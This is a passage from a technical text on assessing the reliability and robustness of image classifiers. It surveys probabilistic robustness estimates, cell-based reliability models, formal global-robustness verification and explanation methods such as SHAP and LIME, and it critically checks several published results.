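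Estimating R(x) is simple when errors are common, because one can add noise to x many times and count the errors. For rare errors, several methods split the problem into stages and multiply the shares from each stage, much as Eshra and colleagues did for overlong answers. Of the 15 estimation methods in Zhao's table, 12 deal with random pixel noise, and only two cover changes such as rotation, which are closer to what happens on a road.

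The two measures can differ widely. In *Non-Parametric Probabilistic Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested ResNet18, a standard image network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The network stayed correct on 97.21% of copies with uniform noise of up to 16/255, but a strong automated attack with the same limit found an adversarial example for essentially every image.

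### Why an average over test images is not a failure probability

The average of W(x) over a test set is the share of images that have no adversarial example nearby. It does not measure how often a camera produces an adversarial example, so it cannot serve as a failure probability. The average of R(x) is closer to a failure probability, but it depends on which images it includes.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, compared 13 training methods using 229 models and seven datasets. They averaged R(x) only over images that the model classifies correctly without noise, because they saw no merit in a wrong answer that stays the same under noise. That is a sensible way to measure robustness, but it leaves out the errors the model makes without noise. The table shows four of their methods for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, with pixel values from 0 to 1. The last two columns show their robustness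 scores multiplied by the accuracy without noise. These products slightly understate the share of correct answers under noise, because noise sometimes corrects an error.

| Training method | Correct without noise | Of these, still correct with noise up to 0.03 | Product, noise up to 0.03 | Product, noise up to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.85% | 97.64% | 92.6% | 44.6% |
| Random noise added | 94.17% | 99.12% | 93.3% | 66.4% |
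| Emphasis on the most harmful random noise (CVaR) | 89.91% | 98.67% | 88.7% | 61.4% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 83.5% | 79.5% |

Adversarial training fits the model to the most damaging altered copy of each training image that an attack can find. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it generally improves probabilistic robustness more than methods designed for that purpose, and the results in the third column are consistent with this. However, the adversarially trained model gives the fewest correct answers of the four in total under slight noise and the most under heavy noise. An assessor can't say which model is most reliable without knowing how noisy the images in use will be.

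*Get Global Guarantees* (Mu and Lim, 2025) counts every image. Its "tower robustness" is the probability that the classifier is correct when both the image and the noise are random. The name comes from the tower law of probability, by which the average of the local averages is the overall average. On CIFAR-10, with noise of up to 8/255 (about 0.03), Mu and Lim could guarantee a tower robustness of over 90.6% for the CVaR model but only slightly more than 80% for the adversarially trained one. The two models are in the same order in the fourth column of the table.

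These guarantees are lower bounds, which Mu and Lim obtain by testing each image separately. For each image they draw noisy copies and use an exact binomial test, with error probability α, to check whether the classifier misreads at most a share κ of all possible copies. If a share A of the images passes, tower robustness is at least

(1 − κ)(A − α) / (1 + α).

When κ and α are both 1% and A is 93%, the lower bound is 90.2% and the upper bound is 99.9%. The upper bound is this high because an image that fails the test may have barely more than 1% bad copies. When κ and α are at their default of 10%, even a perfect model could not score above 74%, so the 90.6% must come from stricter settings.

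Adding noise once to each of the 10,000 test images and counting the errors seems to be an easier way to get a tighter bound. This gives 10,000 independent trials if the images are a random sample. If the classifier gets 93% right, the sampling methods for ordinary failure rates give a lower bound of 92.6% with 95% confidence.

Tower robustness still doesn't measure the probability of failure in use. Mu and Lim show that it equals ordinary accuracy on the data distribution with extra noise added to every image. But photographs from a car already contain the noise of the car's camera, so adding more represents a worse camera than the car's, unless the test photographs were unusually clean. And if the test set has the wrong mix of day and night images, the average will give them the wrong weights.

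### When nobody knows the noise distribution

The assessor also has to choose a noise distribution, and most studies use uniform or Gaussian noise for convenience. Wang and colleagues propose reporting the lowest robustness over a whole set of possible distributions:

C(x) = the minimum of P(f(x + δ) = y) over all noise distributions in the set.

If the set includes distributions that always produce the same change, the least favourable one always produces an adversarial example, so C(x) equals W(x). For smaller sets, C(x) lies between W(x) and the R(x) of any distribution in the set. This resembles conservative Bayesian inference, but uses the least favourable noise instead of the least favourable prior.

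To estimate the minimum, Wang and colleagues train a small neural network to produce noise that makes the classifier fail. The noise is drawn from a mixture of Gaussian distributions, which the network can adapt to the image or its label. They then freeze the network and measure the classifier's accuracy on test images with this noise added. In their main experiment, the ResNet18 correctly classified 76.29% of noisy copies under the least favourable noise they found, compared with 97.21% under uniform noise. Both figures cover only images that it classifies correctly without noise.

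The search can miss the minimum and give too high an estimate, as it evidently did here. The estimate was 64.88% when the noise could depend only on the correct label, but rose to 76.27% when the noise could also depend on the image. The second set of distributions contains the first, so its true minimum is no higher than about 65%. The method shows how optimistic it can be to assume uniform noise, but an assessor should not treat its result as a guaranteed lower limit.

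### The cell-based reliability model

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combined local robustness with the operational profile. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, extended the model and placed it in a larger framework with fault trees and argument templates. The model divides the input space into small cells and computes

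failure probability = Σ uᵢ · eᵢ,

where uᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i and eᵢ is the error rate within that cell. This is the calculation used earlier for day and night driving, with thousands of tiny cells instead of two slices.

Their worked example comes from a challenge set by Siemens Mobility. The inputs are points in a unit square, and each point belongs to one of two classes, which could stand for red and green traffic lights. The task is to train a classifier on a set of labelled points and then give an upper bound on the probability that it misclassifies the next one.

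**Dividing the space.** All points in a cell should have the same correct label, so the cells must be smaller than the distance between the classes. The closest two points of different classes are 0.004013 apart, so Dong and colleagues chose cells with sides of 0.004, which gives a 250 by 250 grid of 62,500 cells. They assume that a minimum distance between the classes exists and that it can be found from the data. This is plausible for photographs of distinct objects, but if two classes meet along a line, the smallest gap in a sample keeps shrinking as more points are added. They suggest monitoring the gap and redrawing the cells when it changes significantly.

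**Estimating use.** The researchers use kernel density estimation, which places a smooth bump on every data point and averages the bumps to get a probability density. A cell's share of use is the density at its centre times the cell's area of 0.000016. This assumes that the data are a representative sample of use, which the researchers acknowledge is often false because developers tend to balance training data across the classes. The step needs no labels, so unlabelled recordings from service could replace the training data.

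The researchers estimate the error rate in each cell by sampling points uniformly within it and counting the classifier's answers that differ from the cell's correct label. If a cell contains labelled points of only one class, they take that class as the correct label for the whole cell. If it contains points of both classes, they cautiously set its error rate to 1. Many cells contain no data, so the researchers run the classifier on random points in the cell and take its most frequent answer as the correct label. This assumes that the classifier does better than random guessing in every cell. Uniform sampling is a further assumption, though probably a harmless one in cells this small.

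**Adding up.** The estimated failure probability is the sum of the products. To get its variance, the researchers combine the variances of all the uᵢ and eᵢ, assuming that the estimates are independent. They then treat the total as normally distributed, so the upper bound with 97.5% confidence is

estimate + 1.96 × √variance.

The unweighted mean error rate of the cells is 0.002982. Weighting by use raises it to 0.004891 because the classifier makes most of its errors near the middle of the square, where points are also most common. The reported upper bound is 0.004899.

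The reported bound of 0.004899 does not match the variance listed in the same table. The variance column lists 0.000004, whose square root is 0.002, so the formula yields a bound of 0.0088. If 0.000004 is instead the standard deviation, the bound is 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.000004 = 0.004899, as reported. Treating the column as standard deviations also reproduces the bounds for two other artificial datasets, up to rounding, so the heading is almost certainly wrong and the bounds are what the researchers intended.

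A margin of 0.000008 is still implausibly small. The bumps have a width of 0.2, or 50 cells, so each data point affects the estimated use of thousands of cells. The errors in neighbouring uᵢ are therefore strongly correlated, and treating them as independent makes the total look much more certain than it is. The formula also treats every cell's label as known.

### Why the estimate falls below the test error

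The classifier's error rate on the test set is 0.0180, which is 3.7 times the model's estimate and far above its upper bound. If the test data represent use, as the model's data are assumed to, the test error directly estimates the same failure probability. Dong and colleagues explain the gap by saying that the classifier is robust and that their model "finds a middle point representing reliability". But a failure probability has a single true value, so two sound estimates of it should agree to within their margins of error. Elsewhere they summarise their approach as reliability = generalisability × robustness, which implies that reliability cannot exceed the accuracy on new data and that the failure probability should be at least 0.0180.

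Chance is an unlikely explanation unless the test set was very small. With 1,000 test points and a true failure probability of 0.0049, 18 or more errors would occur only a few times in a million.

The weights cannot account for the gap either. With Gaussian bumps of width 0.2, no cell can have more than about four times the average weight, however the data are distributed. Even if every error fell in a cell with the maximum weight, the estimate would be only 0.012. If the test set is a fair sample, the measured cell error rates must be too low.

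The majority vote is the most likely cause. Suppose the classifier puts the line between the classes slightly too far to the right. In the cells between the true line and the classifier's line, every answer is wrong, but the answers all agree. The vote therefore labels the wrong answer as correct, and the measured error rate is zero. In empty cells, the procedure measures whether the classifier is consistent rather than correct. With two classes, it can never find an error rate above 50% in these cells.

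A small displacement of the classifier's line would be enough to account for the missing failure probability, which is 0.0180 − 0.0049 = 0.0131. The weighted estimate is 1.64 times the unweighted mean, so cells where errors occur carry on average 1.64 times the weight of an ordinary cell. At that weight, about 500 completely wrong cells would supply the missing 0.0131. A strip two cells wide across the square contains 500 cells, so the line would have to be off by only 0.008, less than 1% of the square's width. Most of the affected cells would also have to be empty. Most cells in the square probably are, since even 10,000 data points could occupy at most 16% of them.

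Results on the two other artificial datasets fit this explanation.

| Dataset | Cells | Test error | Mean cell error | Estimated failure probability | Test error divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens example | 250 × 250 | 0.0180 | 0.002982 | 0.004891 | 3.7 |
| Sparse data | 250 × 250 | 0.0800 | 0.008025 | 0.008290 | 9.7 |
| Dense data | 500 × 500 | 0.0079 | 0.004739 | 0.005249 | 1.5 |

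The gap is largest where data are sparse, which is where a classifier is most likely to be wrong over whole cells that contain no labelled point to reveal the error. Three datasets cannot prove that the vote causes the gap, and it may not be the only cause. If the labelled points in the cells are the training points, as the description of the example suggests, the model also tests the classifier mainly on its own training data, where its error rate is only 0.0005. Correctly labelling a few hundred empty cells near the classifier's line would show how much of the gap the vote explains.

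Zhao and colleagues recognise that the vote fails where the classifier does worse than random guessing, and suggest paying people to label such regions once there is a way to detect them. Until then, the method assumes that the classifier is not consistently wrong in any region. This is a serious weakness in a safety argument, because finding such regions is a large part of the assurer's job.

### From points in a square to images

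The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. Even dividing each pixel's range in half would give the sign classifier's input space 2^65,536 cells. The researchers therefore use a variational autoencoder, a neural network that compresses an image into a few numbers and reconstructs an approximate image from them. They estimate use in this compressed space, which has 8 dimensions for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 16 for CIFAR-10. They measure robustness on full-size images by adding noise to the reconstructions.

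In the first version, Zhao and colleagues divided the compressed space into cells and examined only the most used ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. They suggested choosing enough cells to cover, say, 99% of use and cautiously assuming an error rate of 1 for the rest. That assumption alone would add 0.01 to the failure probability, which rules out any strict reliability claim. They gave no upper bounds for these two datasets.

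| Dataset | Test error | Mean cell error | Estimated failure probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0235 | 0.1066 | 0.0365 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0853 | 0.2381 | 0.2344 |

The estimates are now higher than the test error, by a factor of 1.6 for MNIST and 2.7 for CIFAR-10. The researchers attribute this to image classifiers being less robust. The classifiers are less robust to the noise the researchers add, but that noise may not resemble the changes that occur in use. The researchers choose its size from the distance between the classes, which indicates how far an image can change before its label becomes doubtful, not how much a camera actually changes it. In the later version, Dong and colleagues let every pixel change by up to 0.3 for MNIST and 0.1 for CIFAR-10, on a scale from 0 to 1. Robustness depends heavily on this size. In PRBench, the robustness of the standard CIFAR-10 model fell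 from 97.64% with noise up to 0.03 to 61.65% with noise up to 0.1.

The later version also drops the full set of cells. Dong and colleagues compress and reconstruct each image in the dataset, treat the small region around it as a cell, and pick k of these regions at random. The estimate is the weighted average

Σ wᵢ · eᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the estimated density of use at that image. The uncertainty now comes only from the choice of the k regions, since the researchers assume that errors in the individual wᵢ and eᵢ are negligible.

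This weighting appears to count use twice. If the images are a random sample from use, most of them come from common conditions, so a plain average of the eᵢ already reflects use. For the commuter in the earlier example, who sees a tenth of her signs at night, the failure probability is 0.75%, from error rates of 0.5% by day and 3% at night. If day and night images occupy equally large parts of the compressed space, the density is nine times higher by day. Each day image then gets nine times the weight of a night image, although day images are already nine times as numerous, and the estimate falls to 0.53%. The method always gives common conditions too much weight, so it understates failures that occur mainly in rare ones. The weights would be right if the regions were spread evenly over the space, or if the weights corrected for a known difference between the dataset and use.

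Dong and colleagues plot the estimates against k for normally and adversarially trained models. On MNIST, the weighted estimate is much lower than the plain average and its upper bound is loose, because a few regions have most of the weight. On CIFAR-10, the weights are more even and the two estimates are close. Adversarial training lowers the estimated failure probability on both datasets, but on CIFAR-10 it also raises the test error from 0.0854 to 0.1628. The adversarially trained classifier is therefore rated more reliable even though it makes nearly twice as many errors on ordinary photographs. This rating is right only if noise as strong as the added noise is common in use.

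The main case study is a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment such as pipes and must recognise six kinds of object. The researchers compressed each 256 by 256 colour image to eight numbers and allowed noise of up to 0.06. Use was spread fairly evenly, so the weighted and plain averages were again similar. Adversarial training lowered both. The study covers only whether the vehicle names an object correctly, not whether it locates the object, detects it in time or tracks it. The researchers also removed images showing more than one kind of object, although a real inspection would include such scenes.

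A second study used a physical ground robot that recognises five traffic signs. This time adversarial training reduced the average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, from 0.98 to about 0.81. Dong and colleagues concluded that a large enough loss of ordinary accuracy can outweigh the gain in robustness.

The version for images no longer examines every cell, which was the main attraction of the two-dimensional version. If the dataset lacks an unusual kind of input, no region represents it. Compression also loses information. The reconstructed underwater images kept the essential features of the objects but blurred the background, so a failure that depends on fine background detail may disappear before testing begins. The autoencoder may also badly reconstruct the very signs that the classifier misclassifies.

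The approach could still be useful when the pattern of use changes and labelled data are scarce. An assessor who has sound error rates for each region can reweight them using unlabelled recordings of the new use, without repeating the tests. The approach also suits components with only a few input dimensions, such as simple sensors, where people can label the empty cells that matter. In either case, the assessor can check the result against a modest random sample of labelled inputs from real use, and should trust the sample if its error rate lies well outside the model's bounds, as in the Siemens example. Zhao's 2025 list of open problems still included rigorous methods and complete case studies for extending robustness estimates to claims about whole systems.

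## Proving a property for every input

An estimate from sampled inputs can miss a region where the classifier is wrong. A formal proof covers every input in a set at once, so it leaves no such gap within that set, but it is difficult to make the set large enough.

### What a local proof covers

A local robustness proof shows that W(x) is 1 for one photograph, so the classifier gives the correct answer for every image within the chosen limit of that photograph.

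There are far too many such images to run, so a verifier calculates a range for each neuron from the ranges of the neurons before it. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a tiny network that has two inputs between 0 and 1. One hidden neuron computes their sum and another their difference, and each replaces a negative result with zero (ReLU). The output adds the two. The sum is never negative, so the verifier can treat the first neuron exactly. The difference runs from −1 to 1, so for the second neuron the verifier has to enclose the bend at zero between straight lines. It calculates an output range of 0 to 3, while the true range is 0 to 2. The calculated range always contains the true one, so a range that is too wide may stop the verifier from proving a true property but cannot lead it to prove a false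 one.

Suppose an assessor proves that the sign classifier's answer for one photograph stays the same under any change of up to two grey levels per pixel. The proof covers at most 5^65,536 images, because each pixel can take five values. The classifier accepts 256^65,536 images, so covering them all would take more than 10^112,000 such proofs.

Most of those images are visual noise, and the assessor cares only about the ones a camera might produce. But Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen (2024) point out in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness* that there is generally no formal description of the meaningful inputs. Proofs around real photographs don't cover even the next photograph. If the sign moves one pixel to the left between two frames, pixels at the edges of the digits jump from nearly white to nearly black, far more than two grey levels. So 10,000 proofs probably cover 10,000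 photographs and almost nothing else the camera will record.

### Why the obvious global property is false

The natural way to close the gaps is to demand the same stability everywhere:

for all x and x′: if |x − x′| ≤ ε, then class(x) = class(x′).

Here |x − x′| is the largest change in any pixel, and ε is the limit on it. Every useful classifier violates this condition, because only a classifier that gives the same output for every image can satisfy it. An image that the classifier labels 30 can be turned into one that it labels 60 in at most 255 steps, with each step changing each pixel by at most one grey level. The label must change at some step, and the images just before and after that step are one grey level apart but in different classes.

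### Repairing the definition

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues (2024), in *Verifying Global Two-Safety Properties in Neural Networks with Confidence*, require agreement only where the network is confident. Most classifiers convert their scores into numbers that add up to 1, using a function called softmax, and the largest of these numbers is the confidence. With a confidence threshold τ, the definition is:

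for all x and x′: if |x − x′| ≤ ε and conf(x) > τ, then class(x) = class(x′).

The network may still change its answer at a boundary, provided that it is not confident on either side. The 2026 paper by Athavale and colleagues adds a weaker, symmetric version, which applies only if the network is confident about both inputs:

for all x and x′: if |x − x′| ≤ ε, conf(x) > τ and conf(x′) > τ, then class(x) = class(x′).

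Suppose the classifier reads a sign as 30 with 95% confidence and a slightly altered copy as 60 with 60% confidence. At a threshold of 80%, this pair violates the original definition but not the symmetric one. The symmetric definition is enough if the car ignores every answer below 80% confidence, because it would then ignore the incorrect 60. If the car displays every answer, the assessor needs the original definition, though even that doesn't cover images the classifier reads with low confidence.

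A network that meets the original definition also meets the symmetric one, but the reverse is not always true. Athavale and colleagues show this with a one-input network that answers A for inputs of zero or more and B for inputs below zero. Its confidence exceeds 75% once the input is more than 1.099 from zero, so the two confident regions are 2.197 apart. With ε = 1.5, no permitted pair has one input in each region, so the symmetric property holds. The original property fails because the network answers A confidently at 1.1 and B, without confidence, at −0.4.

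Another repair lets the network abstain. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) defines a network as globally robust if any two inputs within ε of each other get the same class, unless the network abstains on at least one of them. To decide when to abstain, Leino and colleagues use a Lipschitz constant K, an upper bound on how fast each class score can change as the input changes. The network answers only if its top score would still be the highest after falling by Kε while every other score rose by Kε. With K = 1 and ε = 0.5, a score of 7.0 for "50" against 5.8 for "60" is enough, because the worst case is 6.5 against 6.3. If "60" scored 6.2, the network would abstain.

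An answer that passes this check is stable for every image within ε. Two inputs up to 2ε apart therefore cannot get different certified answers, since the network would have to assign the image halfway between them to both classes. The check takes little more computation than running the network, so the car could make it for each image as it arrives, and the gaps between test photographs would no longer matter. But a network that always abstains also satisfies the definition, so the assessor still has to find out how often the network gives an answer that is both certified and correct, which can only be estimated from a sample.

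This approach works well only if K is small. Multiplying the bounds for the separate layers gives a valid K, but it is often too large to be useful. If each of 20 layers can double a difference, K is about a million. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (*LipNeXt*, 2026) avoid this by building networks entirely from operations that never increase the distance between two inputs. They trained such networks with up to two billion parameters on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The largest classified 57.0% of the test photographs correctly, and 41.2% both correctly and with a certificate for changes up to a Euclidean distance of 36/255. For a version trained for a distance of 1, the corresponding figures were 41.0% and 22.4%. For the sign classifier's images, a distance of 1 is about the same as changing every pixel by one grey level. This kind of guarantee now works at a realistic size, but the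 networks are much less accurate than ordinary ImageNet classifiers, which exceed 80%.

### Analysing two copies together

For a network without a built-in limit, the analyst has to prove the global property after training. Local robustness compares one run of the network with a known answer, while global robustness compares two runs, with neither input fixed in advance. The 2024 method of Athavale and colleagues therefore uses two identical copies of the network and feeds them inputs that differ by at most ε. A verifier searches for a pair of inputs for which the first copy assigns high confidence to one class and the second outputs another. If it can show that no such pair exists, the property holds for all inputs. They tested this on networks with up to 15 ReLU neurons.

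The networks stayed so small in large part because the bounds were loose. In the tiny network above, the verifier bounds each copy's output between 0 and 3. If it treats the copies separately, it can only show that their outputs differ by at most 3, even when the inputs differ by no more than 0.1. Tracking the difference between matching neurons gives a much tighter bound. Each hidden neuron's value before ReLU can differ by at most 0.2 between the copies, and ReLU cannot enlarge a difference, so the outputs differ by at most 0.4.

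TwoSafe, the tool that Athavale and colleagues presented in June 2026, tracks such differences with zonotopes. A zonotope is the set of points reachable from a centre by moving a limited distance along each of several fixed directions. TwoSafe calculates one zonotope for each copy, layer by layer, and a third, called the differential zonotope, for the difference between the copies.

TwoSafe gives the two copies a common base point and lets each start up to ε/2 away from it, which describes exactly the permitted pairs of inputs. For inputs between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.1, the base point ranges from 0.05 to 0.95. The inputs 0 and 0.1, for example, share the base point 0.05. If both copies had to start from the same point, the analysis would cover only identical inputs, and if they started independently, it would lose the information that the inputs are close.

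TwoSafe uses linear programming at the output to check each combination of two different classes. For the symmetric property at 90% confidence, it checks whether the top score in one copy can exceed every other score by 2.2 while a different class does the same in the other copy. If this is impossible for every combination, the property holds. If the tool finds a real pair of inputs that violates the property, it is false. Otherwise, the tool splits the zonotopes and repeats the analysis on the parts, which overlap slightly so that it doesn't miss pairs on either side of a cut.

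The table shows the lowest confidence threshold at which TwoSafe proved each property within two hours. The researchers tried no threshold below 0.6.

| Network's task | Inputs | ReLU neurons | ε | Original definition | Symmetric definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting bar exam results | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Classifying particles at CERN | 16 | 2 layers of 40 | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
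| Avoiding aircraft collisions | 5 | 6 layers of 50 | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Recognising activities from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| The same activity network | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.9 |

The proofs for the activity network took seconds and needed no splitting. The collision-avoidance network took nearly two hours and 168,798 splits at a threshold of 0.6. The older tool verified only the bar exam network. On the others it timed out, ran out of memory or reported violations that did not exist, partly because its approximation of softmax can be off by up to 0.40 for a network with five classes.

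These are large advances, but the guarantees are narrow. Each activity sensor's scale runs from −1 to 1, so a change of 0.01 is only 1/200 of its range. For the collision-avoidance network, "global" refers to a box that confines three of the five inputs to narrow bands. The researchers found no point in that box where the network reaches the required confidence. If there is none, the property holds trivially and the proof provides no assurance. In the other cases they found points with enough confidence, but an assessor would still need to know how often the component's confidence exceeds the threshold in use, and what the system does when it doesn't.

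Some networks in use are as small as these, especially on devices with little memory or strict time limits. Image classifiers are much larger. If the first layer of the sign classifier applied 16 filters at full resolution, that layer alone would have more than a million ReLU neurons.

Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen have also applied paired analysis to image classifiers. They measure confidence as the gap between the two highest scores, and search for the smallest gap at which a given change to the image can no longer alter the answer. The search covers all possible images, including static. On classifiers for images of at most 32 by 32 pixels, with three hours per problem, their upper and lower bounds on this smallest gap were 1.9 apart on average, compared with 154.7 for an existing verifier.

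In *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to prove that a network's scores for two similar images never differ by more than a set amount. They tested networks with up to 9,518 neurons, including a road-sign classifier with 6,287. Their tool and the earlier verifier it builds on together solved 42 of 117 road-sign problems. For image classifiers, both images had to lie within a few grey levels of one seed photograph, so the proofs do not cover the space between seed photographs.

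### Certificates after retraining

A proof about a trained network applies only to that network's exact weights. In *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) measured how much the results vary when developers change only the random seed, which determines the random choices in training. They trained ten small networks on MNIST digits until each reached 99.4% accuracy, and ten more to detect frost in images of Mars until each reached 84%. They then tried to prove each network's local robustness around 100 test images, using the same images for all ten networks on a task and allowing five minutes per proof.

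The MNIST networks were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points. But when each pixel could change by up to 0.007, the share of images proved robust averaged 54.3%, with a standard deviation of 28.9 points and a gap of 83 points between the best and worst networks. For the Mars networks, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 11.8 points, depending on the size of the change. Some of this spread may arise because some networks are harder to verify, not less robust, since an unfinished proof counts as a failure.

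Picking the best of ten seeds may not help. When Le and Cao split the test images in half, the networks that did well on one half of the MNIST images also did well on the other, with a correlation of at least 96.6%. For the Mars images, the correlation fell as low as 31.1%. Chance could explain part of this low correlation, because each half had only 50 images and there were only ten networks.

A developer who retrains the sign classifier therefore has to repeat every proof, and can't assume the new version will do as well as the old one, even with the same accuracy. Networks like LipNeXt are a partial exception because their architecture limits how quickly the output can change with the input, and retraining doesn't remove that limit. The developer still has to measure how many images can be certified with the new version.

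### Estimating global robustness by sampling

Sampling tools can handle much larger networks because they only need to run the network. *gRoMA* (Levy, Yerushalmi and Katz, 2023) estimates a separate score for each class. It draws labelled images of the class at random and discards those that the network misclassifies. For each remaining image, it estimates the probability that a small random change to the image shifts the network's confidence in that class by less than a set amount. The average of these probabilities is the class's "global" robustness score.

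Levy and colleagues tested a network with 797,788 parameters on CIFAR-10, using 100 images per class. Testing each class took less than 21 minutes. Aeroplanes scored highest at 99.91%, and cats and ships lowest at 99.52%. The aeroplane images all showed one type of airliner, so that score does not represent aeroplanes in general.

Levy and colleagues stated a margin of error of five percentage points. To calculate the chance of a larger error, they used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of a random sample is likely to stray from the true average if all values lie within a known range. With the full range of probabilities, 0 to 1, 100 images give no useful bound, and 95% confidence would take 738. They instead assumed that the scores of individual images follow a normal distribution and lie within five standard deviations of the average. This put the chance of a larger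 error below 0.16% for every class. But that assumption rules out in advance the rare image on which the network is very fragile, which is what a safety assessor most needs to know about. Even if the assumption is right, a margin of five points is far larger than the differences between the classes.

*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) nevertheless recommends gRoMA for certifying AI systems under regulation and describes its error margin as guaranteed. *Certifying Global Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a similar approach, which accepts a network if its estimated robustness risk is below a chosen threshold. The number of samples needed grows with the inverse square of the error margin, so reducing the margin from five percentage points to one increases the number from 738 to about 18,400.

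These tools' scores are averages, like those for probabilistic robustness, so they do not show that a property holds for every input. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen measured how much sampling can miss. Their verifier found answers that a permitted change could overturn, with confidence leads that were on average 9.2 times the largest found for such answers by sampling a dataset, and 25.6 times the largest found by sampling random images.

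### Pixel distance and real changes

Most of these results for image classifiers cover any pattern of change, as long as the change is small. Fog makes a large change with a particular pattern. Suppose the digits on a sign have grey level 20 and the background 230, and fog replaces 30% of the light with a uniform grey of 180. The background falls to 215 and the digits rise to 68, a change of 48 levels, so a proof that covers changes of up to two levels does not apply. It also would not cover a speck of dirt that changed a hundred pixels by 200 levels and left the rest unchanged.

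Proving robustness to changes of up to 48 levels would not be a sensible remedy, because the proof would have to cover every pattern of changes within that limit, and most of them look nothing like fog. A classifier that reads signs correctly in fog could fail on one of the other patterns. At 105 levels, the permitted images would even include a uniform grey square, which has no correct speed limit.

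It makes more sense to describe the change itself with a formula and prove that the network is robust to it. Kabaha and Drachsler Cohen do this for changes such as brightness, rotation and a black square that hides part of the image. For one MNIST network, they calculated the exact level of confidence in a 2 above which a black three-by-three-pixel square in the centre cannot change the answer to a 3. Other researchers have written formulas for fog, blur and contrast. Such a proof covers real fog or dirt only to the extent that the formula describes what the camera records.

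## From explanations of single decisions to statements about the whole model

Analysts can write formulas only for changes they have thought of, but an explanation of a single decision can reveal a weakness that nobody thought of. Suppose many signs reading "30" in the training photographs carry a small inventory sticker, and the classifier has learned to answer 30 whenever it detects one. If the test photographs come from the same streets, the sticker leads to correct answers there too, so the test error stays low. An explanation may expose this reliance on the sticker before it causes a failure. But each explanation covers only one photograph, which is why Ashmore and colleagues listed the step from explanations to properties of the whole model as an open problem.

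### Explaining one decision

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which gives each feature of an input a share of the model's output. It uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. SHAP reveals the features one at a time, records how much the output changes at each step, and averages each feature's changes over every possible order. While a feature is hidden, SHAP averages the output over the values that feature could take.

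Suppose a photograph of a 30 sign with a sticker has only two features, the digits and the sticker. The classifier's confidence in "30" is 0.10 with both hidden, 0.50 with only the digits revealed, 0.40 with only the sticker revealed, and 0.90 with both revealed. The digits add 0.40 if they are revealed first and 0.50 if they are revealed after the sticker, so their SHAP value is the average, 0.45. The sticker adds 0.30 or 0.40, so its SHAP value is 0.35. The two values sum to 0.80, the difference between the confidence for this photograph and the average confidence. An assessor can see from these values that the sticker contributes nearly as much as the digits.

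Twenty features already give more than a million combinations to evaluate, so for most models the software has to approximate. *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) presents a fast exact method for models built from decision trees, which are common in medicine and finance.

LIME, an older method, fits a simple model around one input. For an image, it greys out random patches, runs the classifier on the altered copies, and fits a linear formula g to the classifier's outputs f by minimising

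Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²,

where the sum runs over the copies z, and π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original. The formula may use only a few patches, and their weights are the explanation.

### Choosing which explanations to read

An assessor cannot read 10,000 explanations and has to rely on a sample. Suppose the sticker decides the answer in 1% of photographs, and the assessor reads 100 explanations chosen at random. The chance that none of them involves the sticker is 0.99^100, or about 0.37. It takes 299 explanations to bring this chance below 5%. If the assessor also overlooks the sticker in half of the explanations that involve it, the chance of missing it in all 100 rises to 0.61.

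Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), who introduced LIME in *Why Should I Trust You?*, proposed a better way to choose, called SP-LIME:

1. Explain every input in the dataset with LIME.
2. Calculate each feature's overall importance, the square root of the sum of its absolute weights across all inputs.
3. Pick the input whose explanation contains the features with the highest total importance.
4. Pick further inputs in the same way, counting only features that the reader has not yet seen, until the reader's time runs out.

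The selection always covers at least 63% of the importance that the best possible selection of the same size would cover.

SP-LIME can be much better than random choice at revealing the sticker's effect. Suppose that in 9,900 of 10,000 photographs the digits have a weight of 0.6 and the red ring 0.2, and that in the other 100 only the sticker has any weight, at 0.8. The importance scores are 77 for the digits, 44 for the ring and 9 for the sticker. SP-LIME first picks an ordinary photograph. A second ordinary photograph would add nothing, so SP-LIME next picks one with the sticker, and the reader sees the faulty rule in the second explanation.

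Real explanations contain many incidental features, which leave the reader less time to examine the sticker. The method also requires identifying patches that show the same thing in different images. This is easy in text because the features are words, but Ribeiro and colleagues left matching image patches to future work.

Their main user study used two classifiers trained to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. One scored 94.0% on held-out messages but only 57.3% on web pages about the same subjects, because it relied on clues such as the word "Posting" in message headers. The other, trained on cleaned data, scored 88.6% and 69.0%. Anyone choosing by the usual test score would therefore have picked the worse classifier. People without machine learning expertise read explanations of six documents and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world.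 When the documents were picked at random, 75% chose correctly, according to the survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), and picking them with SP-LIME raised that share considerably.

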